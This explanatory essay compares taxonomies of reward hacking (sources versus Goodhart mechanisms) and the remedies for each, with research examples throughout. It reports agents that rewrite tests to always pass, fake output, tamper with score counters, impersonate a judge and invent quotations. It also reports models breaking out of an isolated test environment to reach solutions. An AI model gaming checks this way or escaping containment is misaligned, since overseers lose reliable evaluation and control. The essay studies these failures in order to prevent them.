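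*A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) deals with the mixed definitions by classifying each failure in two ways. The first is by mechanism, which can be regressional, extremal or causal. The second is by intent. A failure is "naive" if it results from an honest attempt to optimise the proxy, and "adversarial" if an agent deliberately exploits the proxy for a different goal. If a robot wanted only to use bleach, its failure would be naive, however wasteful it was. This scheme is better than four parallel categories, though it still requires a judgement about the agent's aims.

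A second agent need not be an adversary. In *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim wrote that his paper with Garrabrant had focused "far too much" on an agent and a regulator. He instead proposed five types of multi-agent failure, including accidental steering and failures of coordination. His later paper describes two automated sellers on Amazon that raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars by each setting its price in response to the other's, which could happen without either program intending harm.

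### Gaming an evaluation and degrading it

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, instead distinguish cases by what the system does to its evaluation. In the "Goodhart regime", an agent games a fixed evaluation, while in the "Campbell regime", it makes the evaluation worse. They have proofs for the first regime but only conjectures about the second.

In their model, an agent divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Suppose there are two equally important qualities, the agent has 100 units of effort, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split gives a total quality of 14.1. Now suppose only the first quality earns reward, and the agent gives equal weight to the reward and the designer's true objective. It spends 80 units on the first quality and 20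 on the second, and the total falls to 13.4. Wang and Huang prove that some such loss is inevitable whenever the evaluation leaves out a quality and the agent gives any weight to reward.

In the Campbell regime, the agent also spends effort making its work harder to assess, without altering the evaluator's code. Wang and Huang conjecture that this begins above some threshold of capability. A weak agent gains more by putting all its effort into the work, but as its resources grow, extra work brings smaller returns and degrading the evaluation may become more worthwhile. Just above the threshold, a more capable agent might leave the designer worse off. They say the proof is incomplete because they haven't shown in general that the net benefit of manipulation rises steadily with capability.

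A more basic gap in the conjecture is that Wang and Huang assume an extra payoff from gaming but don't derive it. In the objective used for the proofs, every quality that the evaluation covers adds to the agent's gain, so losing coverage makes the agent worse off. In the example, the agent's own objective would fall from 11.2 to 7.1 if the evaluation stopped covering the first quality. An extra payoff is plausible, since an evaluator that can no longer judge some quality might give full marks for it, but the existence of a threshold depends on that payoff.

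Even if the conjecture is right, an agent in the Campbell regime need not be an adversary in the sense of the middle position. Its objective stays the same as its capability grows, and it may have no goal beyond a high score. An agent can also degrade an evaluation without much capability, as when a robot makes its work harder to assess by pushing a mess into a cupboard.

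## Why the two lists do not line up

The table collects the verdicts on the six sources, with a case for each.

| Source | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial | None of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | Camera that misses messes at random | | Robot that closes its eyes | | |
| Complicated systems | | Scoring bug in Q\*bert | Phantom items in Minecraft | | Bug that makes the reward wrong from the start |
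| Abstract rewards | Independent noise in a learned score | Text unlike any the reward model has judged | Wrong answers that a verifier accepts more often after training | | |
| Goodhart's law | | Three times the usual bleach | Bleach poured down the drain | | |
| Feedback loops | Early lead that arises by chance | | Larger type for popular advertisements | | |
| Environmental embedding | | | Altered score counter | | Self-graded summaries |

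The adversarial column is empty because none of the six sources involves a second agent with its own goal, unless the trained system counts as one. Any other blank means only that no case so far belongs there. The cases are only illustrations, so the number of entries in a column doesn't show how common that failure is.

Every row has at least two entries, so the source of a hack doesn't determine its mechanism. Regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart each appear in at least three rows, so identifying one of them still leaves several possible sources.

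Causal Goodhart appears in all six rows. In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Krakovna and Kumar suggest that regressional and extremal Goodhart matter more for selection, where someone chooses among options, and causal Goodhart matters more for control, where someone acts on a system as it runs. Reinforcement learning trains agents to act, so it is a form of control, which is a reason to expect causal Goodhart in every row.

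None of the six sources corresponds specifically to regressional Goodhart. Ordinary noise doesn't defeat the designer's purpose, so it doesn't need to be on a list of sources of reward hacking. Noise does serious damage only when combined with another condition, such as very heavy tails or a feedback loop that amplifies a chance lead.

### Two early views of causal Goodhart

Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart and that such errors were easy to avoid. He gave the example of choosing between algorithms by their results on test inputs, where these errors can't occur because choosing an algorithm doesn't change how well it performs.

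By then, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had already described a robot that closes its eyes and another that pours bleach away, both of which are causal Goodhart failures by the 2018 definitions. Garrabrant may have overlooked such cases because he was thinking of a different kind of error. One of his human examples was eating caviar to become rich, which mistakes a sign of wealth for a cause of it. The bleach robot makes no such mistake, because pouring bleach away does raise its reward.

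In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), Manheim predicted that causal mistakes would appear when early AI systems were fully deployed, not in limited tests beforehand. He expected this because people used their own understanding of cause and effect to choose which actions were available to the systems of the time, and because test worlds were usually simple and well specified. He mentioned one possible exception, a secondhand story that OpenAI had given a learning system a web browser and a mouse, with odd results that included a crash of the whole system.

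The prediction about timing has not held up well. The phantom items in Minecraft and the StarCraft agents' habit of handing battles to the game's built-in AI both appeared during training. Reward tampering is now common enough in research data to be one of six main categories in *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark with 92,761 rows from 11 public datasets. In one example, a model with access to the file that tests its answers replaces the check with one that always passes.

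Manheim's reasoning has held up better than his timing. He expected trouble as soon as a system could act in arbitrary ways on a complex environment, and developers now give coding agents that freedom during training. A test can also be less limited than its designers intended. In 2026, two OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability broke out of an isolated environment and reached the test's solutions on another company's servers.

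These cases are weaker evidence for the rest of what Manheim said, because he was worried about systems that get cause and effect wrong. A model that rewrites its own test can probably predict very well how that will affect its score.

### What each list describes

A source explains why someone was likely to write or build a bad reward, while a mechanism explains how the reward and the goal diverged once something optimised the reward. Identifying the mechanism requires knowing the goal, the proxy and how the high scores came about, and a source rarely supplies all of this. For example, the same incomplete view led the cleaning robot to regressional Goodhart in one case and causal Goodhart in another.

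The six sources also differ in kind, which is a further reason why they don't match four mechanisms.

Partially observed goals, complicated systems and abstract rewards are conditions that exist before training. A designer can find out beforehand that a camera covers only half the office, that a program has 5,000 components or that nobody can write a rule for helpfulness. Each condition makes a bad reward more likely, but it can also be present when nothing goes wrong.

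Goodhart's law, one of the six sources, is also the name for the whole class that the four mechanisms belong to, so it does not correspond to any particular one of them. If it is read narrowly, as covering only a designer's trust in a correlation, it is another condition that exists before training.

Feedback loops add time. None of the four labels captures the multiplier that connects one round to the next.

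Environmental embedding lets the agent change the proxy, M. If the agent alters a counter, Manheim and Garrabrant's categories apply only if M is the counter's reading. Neither of Wang and Huang's two regimes covers altering a counter, because the agent doesn't change the evaluator's code in either.

One act of reward hacking can have several sources but a single mechanism. Suppose a coding agent edits a test file so that its program passes. The tests cover only part of what the user wants, the software is complicated enough to leave the file open to editing, and the scorer shares a file system with the agent. These conditions match three items on the 2016 list, which help explain why the agent could do this. The mechanism is metric manipulation, a form of causal Goodhart.

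### The boat race

A well-known case has received both kinds of explanation, partly from the same people. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the aim and included the game in an internal benchmark.

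The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets, timing its movement to reach each one just as it reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than a boat can by completing the course normally.

Krakovna and Kumar classify this as extremal Goodhart through a change in regime. The designer expects that following the racetrack is the best strategy under both the goal and the proxy. Under the proxy, it is only a local peak, so racing slightly differently may score less while a completely different strategy scores more. An agent that finds the other strategy has left the region the reward was designed for.

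The sampling test gives this reading some support. If one player in a large collection of games had discovered the lagoon, a search for the highest score would probably pick that player's game. The gap between score and racing can therefore appear under selection alone, as it can with the Q\*bert bug.

The term "extremal" fits the circling boat less well in one respect. The boundary is between two ways of playing and, here too, not at a particular score. Suppose human players average 100 and the boat finishes with 120, earned at a steady rate. It reaches an ordinary score of 100 five-sixths of the way through its run, after circling for most of that time. "Extremal" is therefore reasonable only if it refers to unfamiliar behaviour as well as unfamiliar scores.

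Eight months after publishing this classification, Krakovna and Kumar co-wrote a different explanation. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes the boat's behaviour to poorly designed reward shaping. Shaping means giving an agent some reward on the way to its objective, which makes learning easier. It can also change which strategy is best, unless the extra rewards are "potential-based".

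In its simplest form, a potential-based reward gives every position a value, called its potential, and pays the agent for the change:

extra reward = potential of new position − potential of old position

If the potential is the percentage of the course completed, moving from 20% to 30% earns 10 points and going back loses 10, so a boat that returns to its starting point has gained nothing. But if each CoastRunners target is worth 10 points, a boat that circles through three of them earns 30 points every time.

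Poor shaping and a change in regime are compatible explanations. Poor shaping is a reason the reward was easy to game, so it belongs with the sources, while a change in regime is a mechanism and belongs with the kinds of Goodhart failure. A designer could make the same shaping mistake in a game where the exploit was a causal Goodhart failure.

People could disagree even about which of the six sources explains the boat race. Krakovna and colleagues write as though someone had added rewards to guide the agent. According to OpenAI, the points were part of the game and OpenAI trusted them to reflect racing, which is closer to the "Goodhart's law" item on the 2016 list.

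### Krakovna and Kumar's mapping

Krakovna and Kumar sorted a different list, and their result is much tidier than the table of six sources. They started from a classification of safety problems that distinguishes three descriptions of an agent's objective. The ideal specification describes what the designer wants, the design specification is the objective as stated, and the revealed specification is the objective one would infer from the agent's behaviour. They added two intermediate levels. The model specification is the best proxy the designer's chosen formalism allows, and the implementation specification is the code that runs.

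| Where the gap is | Problem | Kind of Goodhart |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | The formalism cannot fully express what the designer wants | Regressional |
| Model to design | The stated proxy is a poor one, as in the boat race | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | The agent tampers with its reward, as in Rocks and Diamonds | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | The agent explores unsafely | None given |

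Side effects fall in the same row as the boat race, but for a different reason. If a reward ignores whether a vase breaks, strategies that break it and strategies that spare it can both earn the maximum. Many strategies then score as well as the intended one, and most of them are worse for the designer. Krakovna and Kumar call this extremal Goodhart through model insufficiency.

The fit is close partly because of how the list was built. The model level was added to separate regressional from extremal Goodhart, and the implementation level was added to locate causal Goodhart, so the fit is weak evidence that the stage at which an error enters determines the mechanism.

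Two cases from the 2016 sources suggest that the mapping between the two lists does not hold. Rewarding a cleaning robot for using bleach is a badly designed proxy, so the mapping would classify the robot pouring bleach away as extremal, but it is causal under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of metric manipulation. The Q\*bert bug is an implementation flaw, which the mapping would classify as causal, but the evidence from the game suggests it is extremal.

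Krakovna and Kumar could not place adversarial Goodhart. They also pointed out that a poor choice of model could differ systematically from the ideal and so produce extremal effects, which would blur the distinction between the first two rows. In an update, they moved trained systems that develop their own objectives from the third row to the fourth, because such systems can arise even if the code expresses the designer's wishes perfectly.

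In a later review of the post, Krakovna wrote that she still endorsed the mapping. Writing the post had clarified her understanding, and the parts she couldn't match usually involved the concepts that confused her most. She had hoped readers would propose other ways to match the two lists, but few commented. She concluded that connecting different maps of safety problems was less valuable than she had thought.

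The small number of comments is evidence of low interest, not of low value. Krakovna's remark about confusion is a better guide to what this kind of exercise can do. The entries that are hardest to place in the table of six sources also show where definitions are unclear. For example, placing an altered counter requires deciding whether M is a function or a reading.

### A mapping of coding-agent exploits

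A more recent mapping, *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), is based on what agents did. The researchers collected command-line tasks whose automatic checks an agent could pass without solving the task as intended. They prompted three leading models to look for such shortcuts, and published 331 tasks with 3,632 successful hacks, sorted into 11 overlapping categories. Because the models were told to cheat, the counts don't measure how often they would cheat unprompted.

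Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) write in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* that these 11 categories map onto the four Goodhart mechanisms, but they assign only four of the categories to a mechanism. The last column of the table is instead based on the 2018 definitions, with the trained system counted as its designer's optimiser.

| Category | Hacks | Published label | Label under the 2018 definitions |
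|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests but contains no real logic | 2,243 | Extremal | Causal |
| Fabricates the expected output | 1,071 | Extremal | Causal |
| Follows the letter of the instructions but not the intent | 849 | Causal | Depends on the case |
| Reads the checking program or the answers | 529 | Adversarial | Causal |

All four labels change, mainly because Belenky and colleagues cite Manheim and Garrabrant but define the mechanisms differently.

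For Belenky and colleagues, a failure is extremal if, past some threshold, optimising the proxy further reduces performance on the goal. For Manheim and Garrabrant, optimisation must reach a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A program without real logic can get full marks, but so can a program that does the job, so the score itself isn't extreme. Among programs that people wrote to do a job, those that pass the tests generally do it better. The failure is causal because this correlation breaks when an agent produces a pass without doing the job.

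A program without logic could be called unfamiliar, as could a boat circling in a lagoon, but circling scores higher than any way of playing as intended, so a search for high scores leads towards it. Selecting programs that pass does not favor an empty program over a working one, because both pass.

Their definition of causal Goodhart covers only cases where the proxy and goal share a cause that optimising the proxy leaves unchanged. Their example is a model that writes code that passes unit tests without the careful development that normally accompanies passing tests. Manheim and Garrabrant's shared-cause case is almost the reverse, because the regulator changes the cause. The newer definition omits Manheim and Garrabrant's other two cases, in which someone changes an intermediate variable or sets the metric directly, though those cases describe most of these exploits better.

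The category that Belenky and colleagues label causal, following the letter of an instruction while violating its intent, fits neither definition well. That description is close to a definition of reward hacking in general. An agent could meet it by taking a measure to an extreme or by faking the measure, so the description alone doesn't identify a mechanism.

Belenky and colleagues define an adversary as any optimiser that actively exploits the gap between proxy and goal, even if it has no separate goal of its own. An agent that reads the answers fits this definition, but so does one that fabricates its output, which they classify as extremal. Every model in this dataset was searching for a gap to exploit, so the definition would make all 3,632 hacks adversarial.

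They define regressional Goodhart as a correlation that weakens under optimisation. This definition omits the noise that distinguishes the category in the 2018 paper, and it could describe almost any Goodhart failure. They assign none of the exploits to this category.

The seven categories they leave unassigned include some of the clearest cases. In 236 hacks, the agent manipulated timers, counters or scoring, which is metric manipulation almost by definition. In another 428, it replaced or patched system programs or standard libraries, which is probably causal too if the checks relied on the altered software.

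### Other ways to sort the same cases

Other lists use different criteria. Wang and colleagues, for example, sort reward hacks by where they exploit the system, such as the surface features of an answer, the evaluator or the environment. Their environment level includes both reward tampering and tricks with camera angles. In the 2016 list, reward tampering would fall under environmental embedding and the camera tricks under partially observed goals.

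In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz classifies Goodhart failures by what the person or system choosing an action misunderstood. They can be wrong about what causes what, how one quantity depends on another, or how chance factors are distributed. In the bleach example, a designer who overlooks the drain is wrong about causes, and one who expects three times the bleach to clean three times the messes is wrong about how cleaning depends on the amount of bleach. These mistakes correspond to causal and extremal Goodhart, respectively, in the post's appendix.

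The correspondence fails for regressional Goodhart, which Mateusz defines as an action that affects the measure both directly and through the goal. By that definition, a robot that cleans ten messes and also pours some bleach away would be a regressional case. Manheim and Garrabrant would call the extra bleach metric manipulation, because they define regressional Goodhart differently.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* suggests a way to avoid choosing between the lists, which is to label every hack in the dataset with both its Goodhart mechanism and the flaw in the checking program that allowed it. That flaw plays much the same role as a source on the 2016 list. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* had earlier proposed sorting many known examples into Garrabrant's categories, to test the categories or find better ones. The dataset's 3,632 hacks are enough for such a test, but the labellers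 would first have to agree on what the four mechanisms mean.

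## Which list predicts whether a remedy works

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" offers ten preliminary remedies for reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues match only two of them to specific sources, pairing counterexample resistance with abstract rewards, and reward pretraining with feedback loops and environmental embedding. The table sorts all ten by whether they act on a source or a mechanism.

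| Remedy | How it works | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Careful engineering | Test the code and isolate the agent from its reward signal | Source: complicated systems |
| Counterexample resistance | Train learned rewards on inputs that fool them | Source: abstract rewards |
| Reward pretraining | Learn the reward function in advance, then fix it | Sources: feedback loops, environmental embedding |
| Model lookahead | Reward the future the agent plans, so that a plan to replace the reward function loses points | Source: environmental embedding |
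| Reward capping | Limit the highest possible reward | Mechanism: extremal |
| Multiple rewards | Combine several measures, for example by taking the average or the lowest | Mechanism: regressional, and sometimes others |
| Adversarial blinding | Keep the agent from learning how its reward is generated | Mechanism: causal |
| Variable indifference | Stop the agent from trying to influence chosen variables, such as the reward function | Mechanism: causal |
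| Adversarial reward functions | Have a second system look for behaviour that scores well but that people would rate poorly | Any gap |
| Trip wires | Plant a vulnerability and stop the agent if it uses it | Detection only |

A remedy designed for a source of reward hacking can still miss part of it. Pretraining fixes the reward function in advance, which breaks the advertising feedback loop because the function cannot learn from clicks that an algorithm has distorted. Against environmental embedding, pretraining protects only the data that the function learned from, and an agent could still alter the device that runs the function.

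Amodei and colleagues also warn that a reward function that can no longer learn may have other weaknesses. For example, retraining Gao and colleagues' fixed reward models on fresh answers might have prevented the eventual fall in the true score, but it would also have let the chatbot influence its own reward.

Adversarial blinding can also fail, because a robot that learns by trial and error can discover that closing its eyes increases its reward, even if it doesn't know how that reward is calculated.

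### Remedies for each mechanism

In 2017 Garrabrant suggested separate remedies for the four mechanisms. For regressional Goodhart, he advised people to keep choosing the option with the highest score, since it still has the highest expected goal value, and to look for a more accurate proxy. A second proxy with independent error then shows how much they gained. If a state scores 4 but has an expected goal value of 2, the second proxy will read 2 on average.

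For causal Goodhart, he suggested choosing among existing cases instead of changing the proxy, or checking that the proxy causes the goal before trying to raise the proxy. That check would have ruled out bleach use as a reward, because using more bleach doesn't by itself clean anything. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* describes remedies for tampering that change the causal structure so that the agent has no incentive to tamper.

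Garrabrant suggested two remedies for extremal Goodhart, quantilisation, which limits how hard a system optimises, and regularisation. Regularisation includes penalties for drifting from an original model, but these penalties can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. He suggested secrecy for adversarial Goodhart, such as an employer not telling staff which measures it uses, but doubted that this would work against a superintelligent adversary.

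According to *Embedded Agency*, the four kinds tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and then adversarial. If that is right, a designer who weakens optimisation just enough to prevent extremal failures may still face causal ones.

### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in 2015. The designer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as the actions people usually take. The system ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

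Suppose an office has more messes than anyone can clean in a shift, and a designer has records of 1,000 shifts by human cleaners. In 999 shifts, the number of messes cleaned was spread evenly between 5 and 15, and the cleaner used a litre of bleach for every ten messes. In the other shift, the cleaner poured 5 litres of bleach down the drain and cleaned nothing. The robot will copy one of these shifts, and the proxy is bleach use.

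| How the robot chooses | Chance of pouring bleach away | Expected messes cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Any shift at random | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1% | 14.4 |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% | 13.5 |
| The highest score | 100% | 0 |

A quantiliser that samples from the top fraction q of actions picks no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If the proxy ignores some harm, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution, or ten times for the top 10%.

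Garrabrant recommended quantilisation for extremal failures. It also helps with pouring bleach away, which is a causal failure, because it follows his advice for causal Goodhart to pick from existing cases. Its success depends on the hack being rare in the base distribution. If 100 of the 1,000 cleaners had poured their bleach away, they would make up the entire top 10%. Repetition also increases the risk. With a 1% risk on each of 100 independent shifts, the chance of at least one wasted shift is 63%.

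#### Tests of quantilisation

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) tested quantilisation in a small gridworld. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, while each goal tile had a true reward of 0.9. With four goal tiles, an agent using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, spent almost all its time on the tile with the false reward. It observed an average reward of 0.92 but earned a true reward of about 0.01.

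Quantilising agents chose at random among tiles whose observed reward was above a threshold, and their average true reward was between 0.67 and 0.77. Choosing evenly among the four good tiles and the false one would give 0.72. With only one goal tile, the quantilisers' average true reward was between 0.05 and 0.38, because the false tile was no longer rare among the high-scoring options.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, used recordings of human play as the base distribution in three simulated tasks. Quantilisers did better than agents that maximised the proxy in all three tasks, but imitating the human players did somewhat better than quantilising in two of them. Carey's theory guaranteed a benefit only in a pinball game, where the proxy could overrate the agent's play but not underrate it, but the clearest benefit over imitation was in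 a hopping task, and only for the strictest quantiliser.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits on the amount of optimisation because they weaken an agent's planning everywhere. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead training looks. If later outcomes don't affect the training updates, an agent has less incentive to set up a hack now for later reward. This could discourage an agent from changing its reward function in order to collect diamonds and rocks afterwards, but not from closing its eyes, which brings reward immediately.

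### A cap and a second measure in all six sources

Reward capping and multiple rewards are simple enough to apply to every source. The table includes two cases for a source where the mechanism makes a difference.

| Source | Case | Does a cap help? | Does a second measure help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | Robot closes its eyes (causal) | No, this scores the same as a clean office | Yes, if it is a camera the robot can't cover |
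| Complicated systems | Scoring bug in Q\*bert (extremal) | Partly, the bug can then only tie with good play | Yes, if it counts completed levels |
| Complicated systems | Phantom items in Minecraft (causal) | No, they pay as much as real ones | Yes, if it checks that the items work |
| Abstract rewards | Text unlike any the model has judged (extremal) | Yes, it limits undeserved points | Partly, reward models can share errors |
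| Abstract rewards | Wrong answers a verifier accepts (causal) | No, the reward already has a maximum of 1 | Yes, if it checks correctness differently |
| Goodhart's law | Three times the usual bleach (extremal) | Yes, bleach above the cap earns nothing | Yes, if it counts messes removed |
| Goodhart's law | Bleach poured away (causal) | No, the robot can pour up to the cap | Yes, if it counts messes removed |
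| Feedback loops | Larger type for popular advertisements (causal) | Partly, it limits the leader's share | Only if it comes from outside the loop |
| Environmental embedding | Altered score counter (causal) | No, the agent can set the counter to the cap | Yes, if the agent can't reach it |

In the advertising case, suppose the algorithm treats any share of clicks above 60% as 60% when it sets the type size. With a multiplier of 1.5, an advertisement that starts with 55% of the clicks then levels off at about 65% instead of growing past 99.9%. The cap limits the damage, but a worse advertisement can still stay ahead of a better one.

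The Goodhart mechanism is a better predictor than the source of whether capping the reward helps. A cap helps at least partly in all three extremal cases, but in only one of the six causal ones. Three of the sources (complicated systems, abstract rewards and Goodhart's law) each contain one case where a cap helps and one where it doesn't. The mechanism matters because a cap acts only on high scores, which extremal failures usually produce. A designer who knew this wouldn't rely on a cap to stop a robot from closing its eyes.

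Neither list directly predicts whether a second measure will help. For random noise, averaging helps whenever the errors are independent. For a causal failure, it depends on whether one action can raise both measures. Two cameras behind the same shutter fail together, and so do a click count and a purchase count if larger type raises both. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" warns more generally that some bad behaviour may affect all the rewards in a correlated way. The mechanism list comes closer to predicting whether a second measure will help, because Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish causal failures by the variable that someone changes. A designer who knows that variable can choose a second measure that doesn't depend on it.

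Everitt and colleagues' 2017 paper shows how many measures a designer might need. If at most two reports about a state's reward can be false, five reports are enough to identify the true reward, because the true ones always form a majority. Relying on the majority fails if the agent can alter all five.

The source list is the better predictor of whether a remedy works when the remedy removes a condition that allows the hacking. Correcting the code would stop both the Q\*bert bug and the phantom items, although one is an extremal failure and the other causal. A remedy that leaves the faulty code in place, such as a cap, has to suit the Goodhart mechanism.

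### Tests on language models

#### Caps and combined reward models

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of capping the reward used to train a chatbot with 2 billion parameters. The source of the hacking was an abstract reward, and the mechanism was most likely extremal Goodhart, because they found that high rewards were more prone to hacking than low ones. Another language model compared each trained chatbot's answers with the chatbot's answers before reinforcement learning, so a win rate of 50% means no change.

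| Treatment of the reward | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clipped to a range around the running average | 0.0% |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| Smooth cap relative to a reference answer | 70.8% |
| One reward model made by averaging the weights of several | 60.7% |

The smooth cap uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn an answer's lead over a reference answer into a number between 0 and 1. Doubling the lead from 2 points to 4 raises that number only from 0.88 to 0.98. Lower fixed ceilings also reduced hacking in a separate comparison. Clipping may have failed because its limits rose with the chatbot's scores, so it set no lasting maximum.

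These results fit the prediction that caps help with extremal failures, though the details matter. Averaging several reward models also worked, even though Fu and colleagues note that combined reward models can still share errors.

#### Audits

Moya and colleagues tested audits on a causal failure. A small language model had to replace digits according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last two. The prompt contained a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong earlier, so the model could pass by copying it. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct. When the researchers audited every accepted answer and used the results in training, 97.2% of answers were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers still gave 95.2%.

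The audit is a second measure, which a model cannot satisfy by copying the hint. Regularisation alone cannot replace the audit, because it adds no information about which answers are correct. The exploration fixes that failed in the gridworlds also did not correct the flaw in the reward.

#### Debate training

Debate training resembles the adversarial reward function that Amodei and colleagues proposed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had one language model play two roles: a generator that solved a mathematics problem and a critic that tried to persuade a judge that the solution was wrong. The judge was a weaker model that did not change during training. It voted eight times on each solution. If the generator won six votes, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

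Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge. Its solutions called problems flawed, used authoritative language and included comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's ability to recognise correct answers stayed about the same, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

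| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the known answer | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. Avoiding a collapse in accuracy was more useful, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

The source is an abstract reward, since the judge is a learned model. Without a critic, the failure is best described as causal, because impersonating the judge changes the verdict without improving the solution. The critic helps by giving the judge information that the generator doesn't control. Two remedies that used only the generator did worse than no remedy. Showing the judge two solutions at once sped up hacking, while requiring numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and did not stop the decline.

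Adding the critic created a new way to hack the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer ones. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable. All these experiments used mathematics problems with definite answers, and persuasive errors may be harder to spot in less clear-cut tasks.

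### Before and after a failure

An engineer building a system could use the list of sources, and whoever has to explain a failure could use the list of Goodhart mechanisms. The engineer can check for several of the sources before training, when there is no high score to explain.

A theorem from Everitt and colleagues gives the engineer a reason to care about sources. They prove that without assumptions about how the reward might be wrong, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent. In their example, a robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot can't tell from the reward alone whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes is false. An engineer who knows that water can damage the sensor can supply the missing assumption.

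But the engineer also has to choose a remedy, and the choice of a cap or a second camera depends on the mechanism. The engineer can often anticipate the mechanism by asking how the robot could raise its score without cleaning. The person explaining a failure also needs the sources. If an agent edited its tests, the mechanism is metric manipulation, but preventing a repeat requires finding out why the agent could edit them.

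In practice the same people often do both jobs. Kenton and colleagues knew from the start that their judge was weaker than the model it assessed. They didn't learn that long critiques would fool the judge until a critic began to win that way, and then they added the word limit.
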